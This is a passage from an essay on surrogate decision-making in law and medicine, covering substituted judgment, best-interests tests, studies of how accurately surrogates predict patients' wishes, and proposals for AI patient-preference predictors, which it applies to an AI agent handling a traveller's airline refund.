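It is hard to say who is choosing in this thought experiment. If we imagine Saikewicz able to weigh up chemotherapy, we remove the incomprehension that would have made it so frightening, and probably his half-century in institutions as well. The court's test puts the incomprehension back as a fact for the imagined chooser to consider. The chooser is then a competent adult with no history or tastes of his own, thinking sympathetically about a frightened man, as a good guardian would. The guardian whom the judge appointed for the case had recommended against treatment, saying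 this was in Saikewicz's "best interests", for largely the same reasons the court gave.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court partly conceded the point. It accepted that it might have to rely more on objective criteria for someone like Saikewicz, but insisted that the aim was still to find the individual's wants and needs. In a footnote, it quoted the law professor John Robertson, who warned against attributing to people preferences they never had. Robertson argued that when a person's preferences are unknown, the surrogate should follow those of a reasonable, competent person in the same situation.

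Equality gave the court a good reason for wanting the doctrine to cover Saikewicz. Competent people may refuse a painful treatment that offers a few more months. If the law forced everyone without capacity to accept what many sensible people decline, it would be treating their lives and suffering as less important. This is a strong argument for allowing somebody to refuse on his behalf, but it does not show that there was any fact about what he would have said.

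### Which version of her?

People with ordinary histories present a milder form of the same problem. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard, as usually stated, is indeterminate in content and so gives a surrogate little or no guidance. The surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but competence ranges from just being able to follow a doctor's explanation to being able to find flaws in it. The patient's choice may also depend on her beliefs, values, commitments, emotions and mood, and on the circumstances in which she makes it. The usual formula specifies none of these "decision conditions". Until the surrogate fixes them, there may be several answers to what she would have chosen, each correct under different conditions.

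Broström describes several ways to fill the gap. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when she was last competent. That version of her actually existed, but she may have spent her last competent day in pain and terror. He could imagine her at the height of her powers, although a woman of eighty may have had good reasons for abandoning the opinions she held at forty. He could consider what she would characteristically have done, but then he will reproduce her characteristic mistakes. Or he could idealise her, imagining that she has the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and is under no undue influence. Broström and Johansson favour some idealisation, but the more a surrogate improves the imagined patient, the less she resembles the person he is supposed to represent.

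In the refund case, the answer can depend on which version of the traveller the agent imagines. Suppose she usually guards her privacy, but was furious when she wrote her instruction and believed that a doctor's note would get her money back. In that state she would have sent the note at once, but in her usual mood she would have kept her illness to herself. If she had known that an airline might refuse to look at a doctor's note, she might have kept quiet even while furious. An AI agent that considers "what she would have chosen" could therefore defend either answer on route (b).

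There is less to argue about with the voucher, because neither a calmer mood nor better information gives her a reason to want it. The indeterminacy is a problem only when plausible versions of the person would choose differently. Many everyday decisions don't raise this problem, but it is likely to arise in difficult ones, where people most want a standard to help them.

A court can close some of the gap by decree. When English judges made wills for people without capacity, they had to consider the actual patient and what she would "fairly" do with advice from a competent solicitor, as Lord Justice Mummery put it in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *G v Official Solicitor* (2006). This settles how well informed the imagined patient is. The word "fairly" also brings in something besides her preferences, since plenty of people would make an unfair will if they could. (The Mental Capacity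 Act 2005 replaced this approach with a differently structured test.)

### Why should a choice nobody made count?

Even a complete description of the imagined situation would leave a moral question open. Some philosophers have tried to repair the substituted judgment standard with the logic of possible worlds, so that one can imagine a stroke patient as competent without also imagining that she never had the stroke. Johansson and Broström (2011) reply in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* that such a repair may avoid the logical problem but still fail to capture the standard's moral basis.

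The usual justification for substituted judgment appeals to autonomy, and Broström and Johansson test it by listing the reasons for respecting the choices of people who can choose. Making decisions develops our ability to make them, and most of us like being in charge of our lives. We are often the best judges of our own interests, and we are accountable for what we decide. None of these reasons applies easily to an unconscious patient whose daughter works out what the patient would have said. The patient exercises no judgment and is not accountable for the result.

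Harmon's history leads to a harsher charge, that substituted judgment is a legal fiction. On this account, judges thought a payment reasonable, found that the law did not permit it, and made it lawful by attributing a wish to the owner. The cases provide good evidence for this. In 1840 an English court granted a pension from the estate of the Earl of Carysfort, who had lost capacity, to an elderly servant of his. According to an annotation that the Court of Appeals of Kentucky quoted with approval in *Strunk*, nobody could find any supporting evidence, but the court was "satisfied" that the Earl would have approved. The charge also fits *Strunk* and much of *Saikewicz*, but not *duPont*, where the ward had made a plan. The doctrine becomes a fiction when a court no longer has evidence about the person but still describes its decision as what she would have wanted.

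Broström and Johansson think surrogates still have reason to consider what the patient would have wanted, because doing so shows respect. It acknowledges that the patient has a perspective of her own and that the surrogate's has no special standing. On this view, a surrogate who tries sincerely and guesses wrong has done no moral harm merely by being inaccurate. This is hard to accept for someone who will have to live with the guess. If an agent respectfully misjudges the traveller and tells an airline about her illness, its attitude will be little consolation to her. Broström admits that the account is more convincing for patients in a persistent vegetative state than for those who will regain capacity, as the traveller will when she wakes.

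### The life she endorsed

Phillips and Wendler accept much of this criticism of the usual reading of the standard, but they think a better reading survives it. They distinguish two ways to respect autonomy. One is respect for liberty, or not interfering with the decisions people actually make, wise or unwise. Nobody can do this for an unconscious patient who left no directions. The other is helping a person's life follow the plans and values she formed for it, which remains possible after she can no longer decide. They therefore propose that surrogates choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. Imagining what she would have decided is then a useful rule of thumb, because people mostly choose in line with their values.

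Their main example is a patient who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics but can't decide for herself. We can predict with some confidence that she would have refused them. Whether her surrogate should refuse depends on why she avoided needles. If her religion taught that injections violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline. But if she had a fear of needles that she regretted, thought baseless and never managed to overcome, giving in to it on her behalf would not respect her.

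They use a similar example against the philosopher Daniel Brudney, who thinks surrogates should continue the life the patient actually led. A man loves his family, but whenever he makes medical decisions he loses his temper, ignores his relatives' interests, and apologises afterwards. A surrogate who continued his life as he led it, or who did what he would have chosen, would ignore those interests again, and the man would not be grateful.

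This approach avoids some of the indeterminacy, because what a patient valued is a fact about her actual life. The surrogate also doesn't have to find a single right answer, since several treatments may fit her values equally well. Phillips and Wendler see no value in predicting which pair of socks a patient would have picked. However, people endorse different things at different times, and the proposal to follow the most recent values she held while competent will not help much if she was ambivalent to the end. The account also does not help with Saikewicz, because Phillips and Wendler limit it to people who once had capacity.

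A surrogate who dislikes the patient's choices can always call them weaknesses and claim that the patient's better self would choose differently. In both examples, the evidence against the choice comes from the patient, who regretted the fear or apologised for the temper. Without such evidence, a surrogate who overrides a choice the patient would predictably make is probably following his own values.

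Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder move further from hypothetical choices. Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* reports Sulmasy's complaint that doctors go straight to "What would the patient have wanted?", which relatives often cannot answer, and neglect what relatives do know, namely what kind of person she is and what she cares about. On the model that he and Snyder propose, the family describes the patient's values, the doctor helps to work out her interests in the clinical situation and makes a recommendation, and together they reach the best judgment they can about what is good for her in particular. A written directive serves as a guide, and ideally it states whether she wants people to follow it strictly or loosely. (A user could usefully tell an AI agent the same thing about her instructions.)

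Sulmasy and Snyder's approach will usually lead to the same decision as Phillips and Wendler's endorsed-life approach. Phillips and Wendler illustrate the difference with a Jehovah's Witness who wanted above all to live without blood transfusions. Under the endorsed-life approach, he should not receive one. Sulmasy and Snyder's approach would still require his surrogate to weigh the damage to his interests against the years of life he would gain, so the surrogate might refuse blood for an old man and accept it for a young one. This seems a serious objection to Sulmasy and Snyder's approach. The man had already decided that extra years were not worth a transfusion, and a surrogate who weighs the two again sets aside the value that mattered most to him.

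Dana Howard's account is the closest to agency law. In *The Medical Surrogate as Fiduciary Agent* (2017), Howard argues that a surrogate acts on the patient's behalf as an agent and also decides on her behalf as a fiduciary. Howard rejects the view that the surrogate is an obedient agent carrying out a will the patient has already settled, as well as the view that the surrogate is a custodian who protects her interests. On this account, a surrogate must therefore sometimes depart from an advance directive because doing so best represents the patient's will, whether or not it is also better for her.

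A woman who watched her brother spend his last years on a ventilator might sign a directive refusing "any breathing machine". If a bee sting later closes her throat and she would recover after two days on a ventilator, a surrogate who consents disobeys her words but may well do what she meant. DeMott's principle that an agent should interpret instructions loyally leads to the same result, as does the exception in *Roe* for changed circumstances.

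### Predicting her choice and finding one she would endorse

To predict a choice, one needs to know how a person behaves. To find a choice she would endorse, one also needs to know what she thinks of her behaviour. The two usually coincide, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other. (How well people and machines manage the prediction is a separate, empirical matter.)

Suppose the traveller tends to tell strangers too much. When a customer-service clerk pushes her, she explains her whole medical history, then writes to her sister that she regrets it. An AI agent with access to her correspondence finds five old complaints to companies, all of which mention her health. If the agent tries to predict what she would do, it will choose route (b), and it will probably be right. If it looks for a choice she would endorse, it will give weight to the letters to her sister and keep the illness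 out of the claim.

The same difference can affect route (a). Perhaps she usually gives up when a company says no, but wishes she were firmer. An agent that copied her would drop the claim after the first refusal, while an agent guided by what she endorses would write back and cite the airline's rules again. Many people would be glad to have the second kind of agent, which lacks their worst habits.

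But the method becomes risky when it points towards an act she has always avoided. Suppose she hides her illness out of shame, but has told her sister that she hopes to become more open about it. An agent could reason that disclosure belongs to the life she endorses, and tell the airline. But she may have wanted to choose whom to tell first, and she probably wouldn't have chosen an airline. Unlike the patients in these cases, she can also speak for herself, so the agent can respect the decisions she actually makes, which Phillips and Wendler think is impossible with an unconscious patient. If the agent asks and she tells it to keep her illness out of the claim, it should do so, even if it has good evidence that she will later wish she had been braver.

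## How well can anyone predict what another person would have chosen?

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a surrogate predicted her choice correctly, so researchers study people who can still decide for themselves. They describe an illness and a treatment, ask each person what she would want, separately ask her husband or another likely surrogate to predict her answer, and compare the two.

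### Right two times in three

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined the results of 16 such studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 hypothetical scenarios. The surrogates' predictions matched the patients' answers 68 per cent of the time.

More than nine in ten of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or sustain life. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same authors, reprints one of them. The patient has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke and cannot breathe without a machine. Recovery is unlikely, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

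Random guessing would get half of such yes-or-no questions right, so the surrogates did better than chance. But beating chance is easy when most people want the same thing. If four in five people would refuse a treatment, anyone who predicts refusal every time will be right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

In the 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rival of this kind. Opinion polls suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them even a slim chance of an acceptable life, and that most do not want to live permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. The rule based on these polls predicted that a patient would want treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering those abilities, and would otherwise refuse. In the scenarios where the rule could be applied, it matched patients' answers 78.5 per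 cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates. Surrogates probably scored higher here than in the full review because these scenarios were easier. Applying the rule took some judgement, because many scenarios gave no exact odds and the researchers had to treat words like "unlikely" as a poor prognosis.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks families should decide because they know best. But the rule and the family can be equally accurate on average and still be wrong about different people. The rule is wrong about every patient who wants to be kept alive in a permanent coma, while the wife of such a patient may know that he wants this. For the majority, who don't want it, a spouse may be no more accurate than the rule, and may even do worse by second-guessing it.

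In the 2006 review, surrogates were no more accurate when people had chosen them or had talked things over with them beforehand. Later evidence on talking is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which it mainly made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, but also studies in which surrogates who had done more planning made more precise judgements.

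Their own study used a Swiss survey of people aged 50 and over from 2019 and 2020 to compare what 667 respondents believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners had said. On three questions about medical treatment, respondents got 1.9 right on average. Always giving the most popular answer would have scored about 2.2, since 95 per cent of the sample would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59 per cent would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. The comparison is a little unfair to respondents, because they could also answer "no idea", which earned no points.

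Over 80 per cent of the respondents felt that they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt they knew the treatment preferences very well predicted them better, scoring about half a point higher, out of three, than those who said they knew little. But 42 per cent of the respondents who thought they knew their partner's wishes were wrong about how much it mattered to the partner to choose where to die.

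### Patients change their minds

The preferences a surrogate is trying to predict may also change. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues asked 104 patients with advanced cancer whether they preferred care that would prolong life or care that would keep them comfortable. A month later, 81 per cent gave the same answer, and 68 per cent never changed it during up to three months of follow-up. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86 per cent of 85 older people in Granada kept their preferences over 18 months.

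Reviewers have drawn opposite lessons from such studies. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) examined 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients and found that in 10 of them, at least half of the patients changed their minds. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis seemed to drive many of the shifts.

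The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they changed an answer at least once, even if they later returned to their first choice, so the total can only grow as researchers ask again. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who had changed an answer. Part of that rise comes from the definition, but it also means that earlier studies, which often asked only twice, would have missed many changes.

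A surrogate's 68 per cent accuracy seems less poor given that patients often disagree with themselves. But a surrogate can predict a patient's answers more reliably than the patient repeats them. Suppose a woman has a settled preference, and each answer she gives has a 90 per cent chance of reflecting it. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a husband who knows her preference will match any one answer 90 per cent of the time. If her preference has changed, though, his knowledge of the old one will mislead him. We can't tell from a low retest score whether a patient's preference has changed or only her answers have varied, so the question of which version of the patient a surrogate should consult also makes the surrogate's accuracy hard to measure.

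### Surrogates see themselves in others

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. They predicted that their partners would choose much as they themselves would. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from a different attitude to risk rather than from misjudging what the partner wanted.

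Projection can be fairly accurate even with no knowledge of the other person. For the treatment that four in five people would refuse, someone who assumes that a complete stranger shares her preference will be right 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Real surrogates scored the same, but that is a coincidence. Projection works badly when either person's preferences are unusual. A woman who would want every possible treatment will be wrong about most of the people she might have to decide for, and always in the same direction.

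### Some patients would forgive a wrong guess

Accuracy may matter less to patients than it does to researchers. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* concerns how much leeway people would give a surrogate to depart from their stated wishes when deciding whether they should take part in medical research after losing capacity. A month after a group deliberation session, 71 per cent of the participants who had attended would have given their surrogate leeway even over a high-risk gene transfer trial, and they were more willing to do so than a control group.

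This weakens the case for judging surrogates by accuracy alone. If a father trusts his daughter to overrule him, a decision that departs from his stated preference may still be what he wanted. He might nonetheless object to a careless guess. He may give her this leeway because he expects her to know things when the decision comes that he cannot know now, or because he wants to spare her the feeling that she failed him. Both reasons depend on who she is, so his trust in her is little evidence of how much leeway he would give a hospital administrator or a computer program.

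### Predicting from other people's answers

The 1 per cent rule treated all patients alike. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a method that would account for differences between patients, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, their attitudes and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient was to want a given treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had already described how this might work for a well-educated Native American man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would too.

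*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues also drew on, and tried to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, measured on people whose answers were not used in training.

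The model's accuracy of about 70 per cent is a modest achievement. In Meier and colleagues' smaller sample, 63 per cent wanted resuscitation, so if the larger group was similar, answering "yes" for everybody would have been only some seven points less accurate. The model is still a real improvement on asking a spouse, and hospitals could make it available to patients who have no spouse to ask.

Critics object that using such a predictor fails to respect the patient even when the prediction is right, because the prediction is based on what other people want and not on the patient's own reasons. Defenders of the predictor can reply that a surrogate who doesn't know the patient's reasons is in no better position. The objection is stronger when evidence about the individual exists and the predictor doesn't use it.

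### Predicting from a person's own words

In a later proposal meant to meet this objection, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a *personalised patient preference predictor*. The predictor would be a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) further trained on the patient's own emails, health records, interviews or questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could consult it as a kind of simulation of the patient. Earp and colleagues have not yet completed a detailed prototype, and Ahmad (2025) notes in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that no hospital has used an AI surrogate clinically.

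Some of the objections concern reliability, since language models can give inconsistent answers and small changes in the wording of a question can alter them. Starke and Jox, two critics who also helped to build the Swiss predictor, worry that a personalised model might attribute to a patient with unusual views whatever opinion was most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that engineers can adjust how strongly the personal data shapes the model, and that only experiments will show how well this works. Some critics want certainty before they would let anyone act on a prediction, and Earp and colleagues reply that no human surrogate can offer it either.

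Another objection is that a language model does not understand why a patient wants something. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing Grandpa would refuse treatment is useful even if nobody knows why he would. That is right for prediction alone, but a surrogate sometimes needs the reason to decide what to do with the prediction. Phillips and Wendler's patient who always refused injections may have had a religious objection or a fear that she regretted. If a tool predicted only that she would refuse, the surrogate could not tell whether to follow the prediction. Earp and colleagues also suggest that a model could supply evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

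Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this kind of example counts against the proposal. If the patient's files contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly, with more context than a generated answer would preserve. If they contain none, the model will still produce something plausible, but at best it will reflect what people in general want. This seems largely right about the old email, which is more useful to a family than any simulation of the man who wrote it. In a middle case, though, thousands of messages each reveal a little and none settles the matter. A model might detect a pattern there that no relative would have time to find. Whether it does is an open question, and a tool that finds and quotes the messages would be easier to check than one that generates answers in the patient's name.

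Ahmad raises two further problems. A model may go on representing values the patient has since abandoned, which he calls the "frozen self", and the findings on changing preferences make this a serious possibility. Some errors also do more harm than others, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, the patient may die, whereas doctors and relatives can still review a wrong prediction that the patient would accept it. *Patient preference predictors revisited* adds that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which matter in an intensive care unit, where the outlook can change within days.

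Even the defenders accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about someone who has lost capacity. A patient who recovers may not want what she wanted before the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on competent people with hypothetical scenarios, as the surrogate studies did, and also on people close to losing capacity, whose wishes researchers could record shortly beforehand. They also report a simpler idea from two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that the model could draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it.

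### What happens when language models try

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in a small study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, using a prototype built on GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. Fifteen people in Singapore trained the prototype to act as their proxy, then considered five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a family in disagreement. The participants and the prototype agreed on 86.7 per cent of the decisions.

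That is well above the 68 per cent for human surrogates, but the two figures are not comparable. Fifteen people and five scenarios make only 75 decisions, and several of the scenarios may have been easy, since most people want resuscitation when they have a treatable infection. The prototype also had an easier task, because the participants had just told it what they cared about, while the spouses in the surrogate studies had to rely on what they had picked up over the years. Its score suggests that a language model can apply preferences a person has recently stated, but it is weaker evidence that a model can infer preferences from a lifetime of messages.

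In a higher-profile study from outside medicine, cited by Earp and colleagues, researchers used interviews to personalise a language model, which then predicted people's attitudes, values and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy. Earp and colleagues describe this as approaching people's own consistency when they answer again after two weeks. However, researchers sometimes express a model's accuracy as a fraction of the person's own consistency. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and a model matches 68 per cent, it scores 85 per cent by that measure.

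Knowing what somebody values also doesn't guarantee acting on it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two medical cases, each with a short statement of what the patient cared about, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the statements moved the ratings by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the expected direction only five times out of eight. Telling a model to list the patient's values before it reasoned about the case did not make it more responsive to them.

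The models' starting points differed by more than that. When no preferences were stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2.0. The choice between these two models could therefore affect the advice more than anything the patient said, which resembles human projection. The evidence is limited to two cases and the models' own ratings, and newer models may behave differently. A small shift may also be correct when the medical facts leave few reasonable options. But a doctor who reads "given your preference for comfort" at the top of a recommendation should not assume that the preference changed it.

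### From resuscitation to refunds

Most people have never decided whether to go on living with a ventilator, so a surrogate has no earlier decisions to learn from. An AI agent handling everyday tasks may have hundreds of its user's past purchases, complaints and replies to consult, and the user can tell it the next day what it got wrong. It might well predict such everyday choices with better than 68 per cent accuracy. The medical studies don't show how much better, because they covered choices about resuscitation and feeding tubes, not whether someone would mind an airline knowing that she is ill.

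An agent also makes many more guesses than a surrogate. If it is right about each of its user's preferences 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of making twenty guesses without a mistake. Most of the mistakes will be trivial, such as a greeting that is too formal. As with Ahmad's resuscitation orders, average accuracy does not measure whether the few serious mistakes can be corrected.

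The crude 1 per cent rule has the same strength and weakness when applied to AI agents. An agent hardly needs to know its user to respect limits that nearly everyone shares. Few customers want a stranger to read their medical records, so an agent that assumes nobody does will seldom be wrong. But customers differ on whether they would take a voucher like the one in the refund case, and a predictor that used population data could easily accept it on the traveller's behalf. Her own statement that she will not fly with this airline again settles the question. The agent has to find that message and give it proper weight, but as Marchegiani's argument implies, it does not have to simulate her.

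It is harder to predict whether she would want a company to know about her illness, because she may never have written anything on that question. A model trained on her correspondence would still answer if the agent asked, in a style close to hers. If most people in its original training data mention their illnesses freely when money is at stake, the model may answer that she would too, and the agent couldn't tell from the wording that the answer came from their writing rather than hers.

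## When should the principal's interests replace a guess at their wishes?

When there is little evidence of someone's wishes, a surrogate can stop guessing and consider what would be good for her instead. In American law this is generally the last resort, after expressed wishes and substituted judgment. In England a person's wishes are part of her best interests, and a German who steps in for an absent neighbour must consider the neighbour's interest and will together. These rules usually lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when the person would probably have chosen something bad for her, or when nobody can tell what she would have chosen.

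### Three tests for Claire Conroy

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *In the Matter of Claire C. Conroy* (1985) concerns an 84-year-old nursing home resident who could not speak, leave her bed or swallow enough to live on, and who was fed through a tube in her nose. She sometimes moaned when staff moved her and smiled when they combed her hair. One doctor called it "an open question" whether she felt pain. Her nephew and guardian, Thomas Whittemore, asked for permission to remove the tube.

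In *In re Conroy*, Claire Conroy's nephew believed that she would never have agreed to a feeding tube, and he was in a good position to know. According to Siegal (1986), he had known her for over fifty years, and the court found that her interest was his only concern. He had already refused an amputation that two surgeons recommended to save her life, and she had not died of the gangrene.

Conroy died with the tube in place while the case was on appeal. The judges decided it anyway and set three tests for withdrawing treatment from nursing-home patients like her. Under the *subjective test*, treatment may stop if it is clear that the patient would have refused it in the circumstances. The *limited-objective test* requires less evidence of the patient's wishes. According to Casebriefs' *In re Conroy*, there must be trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused, and the burdens must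 also clearly outweigh the benefits of the patient's life.

The *pure-objective test* is for patients who left no trustworthy evidence of their wishes. It has two conditions, which Dresser (2004) quotes in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*: the burdens of the patient's life must "clearly and markedly outweigh" its benefits, and her pain must be so severe, recurring and unavoidable that continuing treatment would be inhumane. A surrogate who knows less about the patient's wishes must therefore show more harm before he may stop treatment.

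Justice Handler, dissenting in part, objected that the condition about pain made pain the only measure of a patient's interests and ignored dignity, dependence and humiliation. A permanently unconscious patient feels no pain, so she could never meet the condition. Conroy might not have met it either, because her doctors were unsure whether she could feel pain. But the majority's caution is understandable. Dresser notes that healthy people may undervalue life with an illness they have never had, and that families tend to underestimate their elderly relatives' quality of life. A judge who considers only severe pain has less room to decide that somebody else's life is undignified.

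### What guardians and surrogates must do now

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt, has since written the usual order into its guardianship act. The commission published the current version in 2017, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Policy reform*. As AARP's *Adult Guardianship* summarises the rule, a guardian chooses what the person would be expected to choose, unless that would unreasonably harm her or the guardian cannot determine her preference. The guardian decides what is objectively best only in those two cases.

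The previous version required guardians both to consider the desires and values of the ward (the person in their care) and to act in her best interest "at all times". Frolik and Whitton argue that this double duty failed to promote wards' self-determination. Under it, a nervous guardian could consider an elderly man's wish to stay in a house with steep stairs, note it in the file and still move him out. Under the newer rule, the guardian should normally let him stay, and the word "unreasonably" implies that he may run some risk of falling.

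The commission has a separate model act for medical decisions, which orders the steps a little differently. *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?* (Frolik, 2007) quotes New Mexico's version. A surrogate follows the patient's instructions and known wishes, and otherwise decides according to her best interest, taking account of her personal values as far as the surrogate knows them. The statute has no separate step for working out what she would have chosen. Suppose a woman always prized her independence but never mentioned feeding tubes. The guardianship act treats her love of independence as evidence of what she would choose, while New Mexico's statute uses it to help determine what is best for her. The commission revised its health-care act in 2023 and kept wishes ahead of interests.

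### England puts wishes inside best interests

David James had been a professional musician for more than fifty years. In 2012 he spent months on a ventilator after an infection. A stroke and a cardiac arrest left him severely disabled, but he could still smile at his wife and turn the pages of a newspaper. The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which decides such cases in England and Wales, to declare that doctors could withhold resuscitation, kidney support and drugs for dangerously low blood pressure if he got worse. The UK Supreme Court reviewed the case in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013).

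Everyone who decides for an adult without capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 lists what the decision-maker must consider, as far as he can reasonably find it out:

- the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity;
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she had capacity;
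- the other factors she would be likely to consider.

He must also consult her carers where practicable, help her take part in the decision, and consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity.

The doctors thought the treatments would be burdensome and do little good. The family replied that James enjoyed their visits and had been determined to beat cancer, so he would want to fight this too. An independent specialist first reported that even the existing treatment was inappropriate, because James would never function as a musician again. The trial judge, Peter Jackson, gave that specialist's later opinion no extra weight. He refused the declaration and said that recovery meant returning to a life James himself would consider worthwhile.

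The Court of Appeal reversed him. There, Lady Justice Arden reasoned that if a patient's wishes are in doubt, the court should assume that he would act as a reasonable person would, and that a reasonable person would reject these treatments. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, disagreed. She wrote that the purpose of the test is to consider matters "from the patient's point of view". She nevertheless upheld the Court of Appeal's declaration because James's condition had worsened sharply between the trial and the appeal. He had died on 31 December 2012.

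This is still not substituted judgment. Lady Hale pointed out that a patient's wishes do not have to prevail, and that they may have changed since he fell ill. But they help to determine what is good for him. For example, she said, it cannot be in a patient's best interests to eat something he dislikes when an equally nutritious meal is available. If an adult with capacity has made a valid advance refusal that covers a treatment, doctors may not give that treatment, whatever they think of his interests.

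American and English guardians may therefore consider much the same evidence but use it differently. An American guardian who is confident that the ward would choose an option somewhat bad for her normally has to choose it. An English guardian in the same position has to weigh the ward's wish against the harm, and the law does not fix how much the wish should count.

### The dispute over "will and preferences"

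*Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015) shows how much a wish can count. Mr B would die without an amputation, but he did not want one and lacked capacity to make the decision. Peter Jackson, the trial judge in James's case, went to meet him and then ruled that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests. Series (2016) discusses the case in a debate about whether the English test is compatible with Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

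Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that best interests is not an acceptable standard for adults. If nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says decision-makers should use the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Its reasoning is based on equality. An adult without a disability may refuse an amputation for a foolish reason, so others should not be able to overrule a disabled adult because they consider his reason foolish.

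Some governments read the convention less strictly. When Australia ratified it, for example, it declared its understanding that the convention allows substitute decisions as a last resort. The committee's standard is also difficult to apply in practice. A delirious man may pull out the drip he agreed to yesterday, and his present preference then conflicts with his settled will. Someone must also still decide for a patient who has left no evidence of what they would want.

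The committee's standard does have an advantage over substituted judgment for people like Joseph Saikewicz, who had never been able to choose his own treatment. A surrogate could start from how he reacted to needles and strangers, instead of imagining what he would choose if he were competent. Conroy had pulled at her feeding tube. Under the committee's standard, a surrogate should consider whether this meant she wanted it out, though she might only have found it uncomfortable.

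### Acting for a neighbour who never asked

Section 677 of the German Civil Code covers people who manage someone else's affairs without instructions or other authority. For example, if you call a plumber because a pipe bursts while your neighbour is on holiday, you must handle the matter as his interest requires, taking account of his actual or presumed will. Unless something suggests otherwise, German courts generally presume that he wants what is in his interest. They therefore treat his interests as evidence of his will, whereas American law usually turns to a person's interests when it can't establish what that person would have wanted.

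Under Section 678, if you step in against the principal's actual or presumed will, and should have realised this, you must pay for any resulting damage, even if you did the work carefully. For example, if a neighbour has told you never to let anyone touch his antique boiler and you have it repaired anyway, you are liable for any damage that results, however sensible the repair was.

Under the exception in section 679, the neighbour's contrary will does not count if, without your help, he would fail to perform in time a duty whose performance is in the public interest, or a statutory duty to support someone. If his garden wall is about to fall into a busy street, you may have it propped up even if he would rather save the money. The exception protects passers-by and dependants, and does not let you overrule him because you know better what is good for him.

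Section 681 also requires you to tell him what you have done as soon as practicable, and to wait for his decision unless delay would be dangerous. This rule suits an AI agent whose user is asleep, although an agent with instructions is not in the same legal position as the helpful neighbour.

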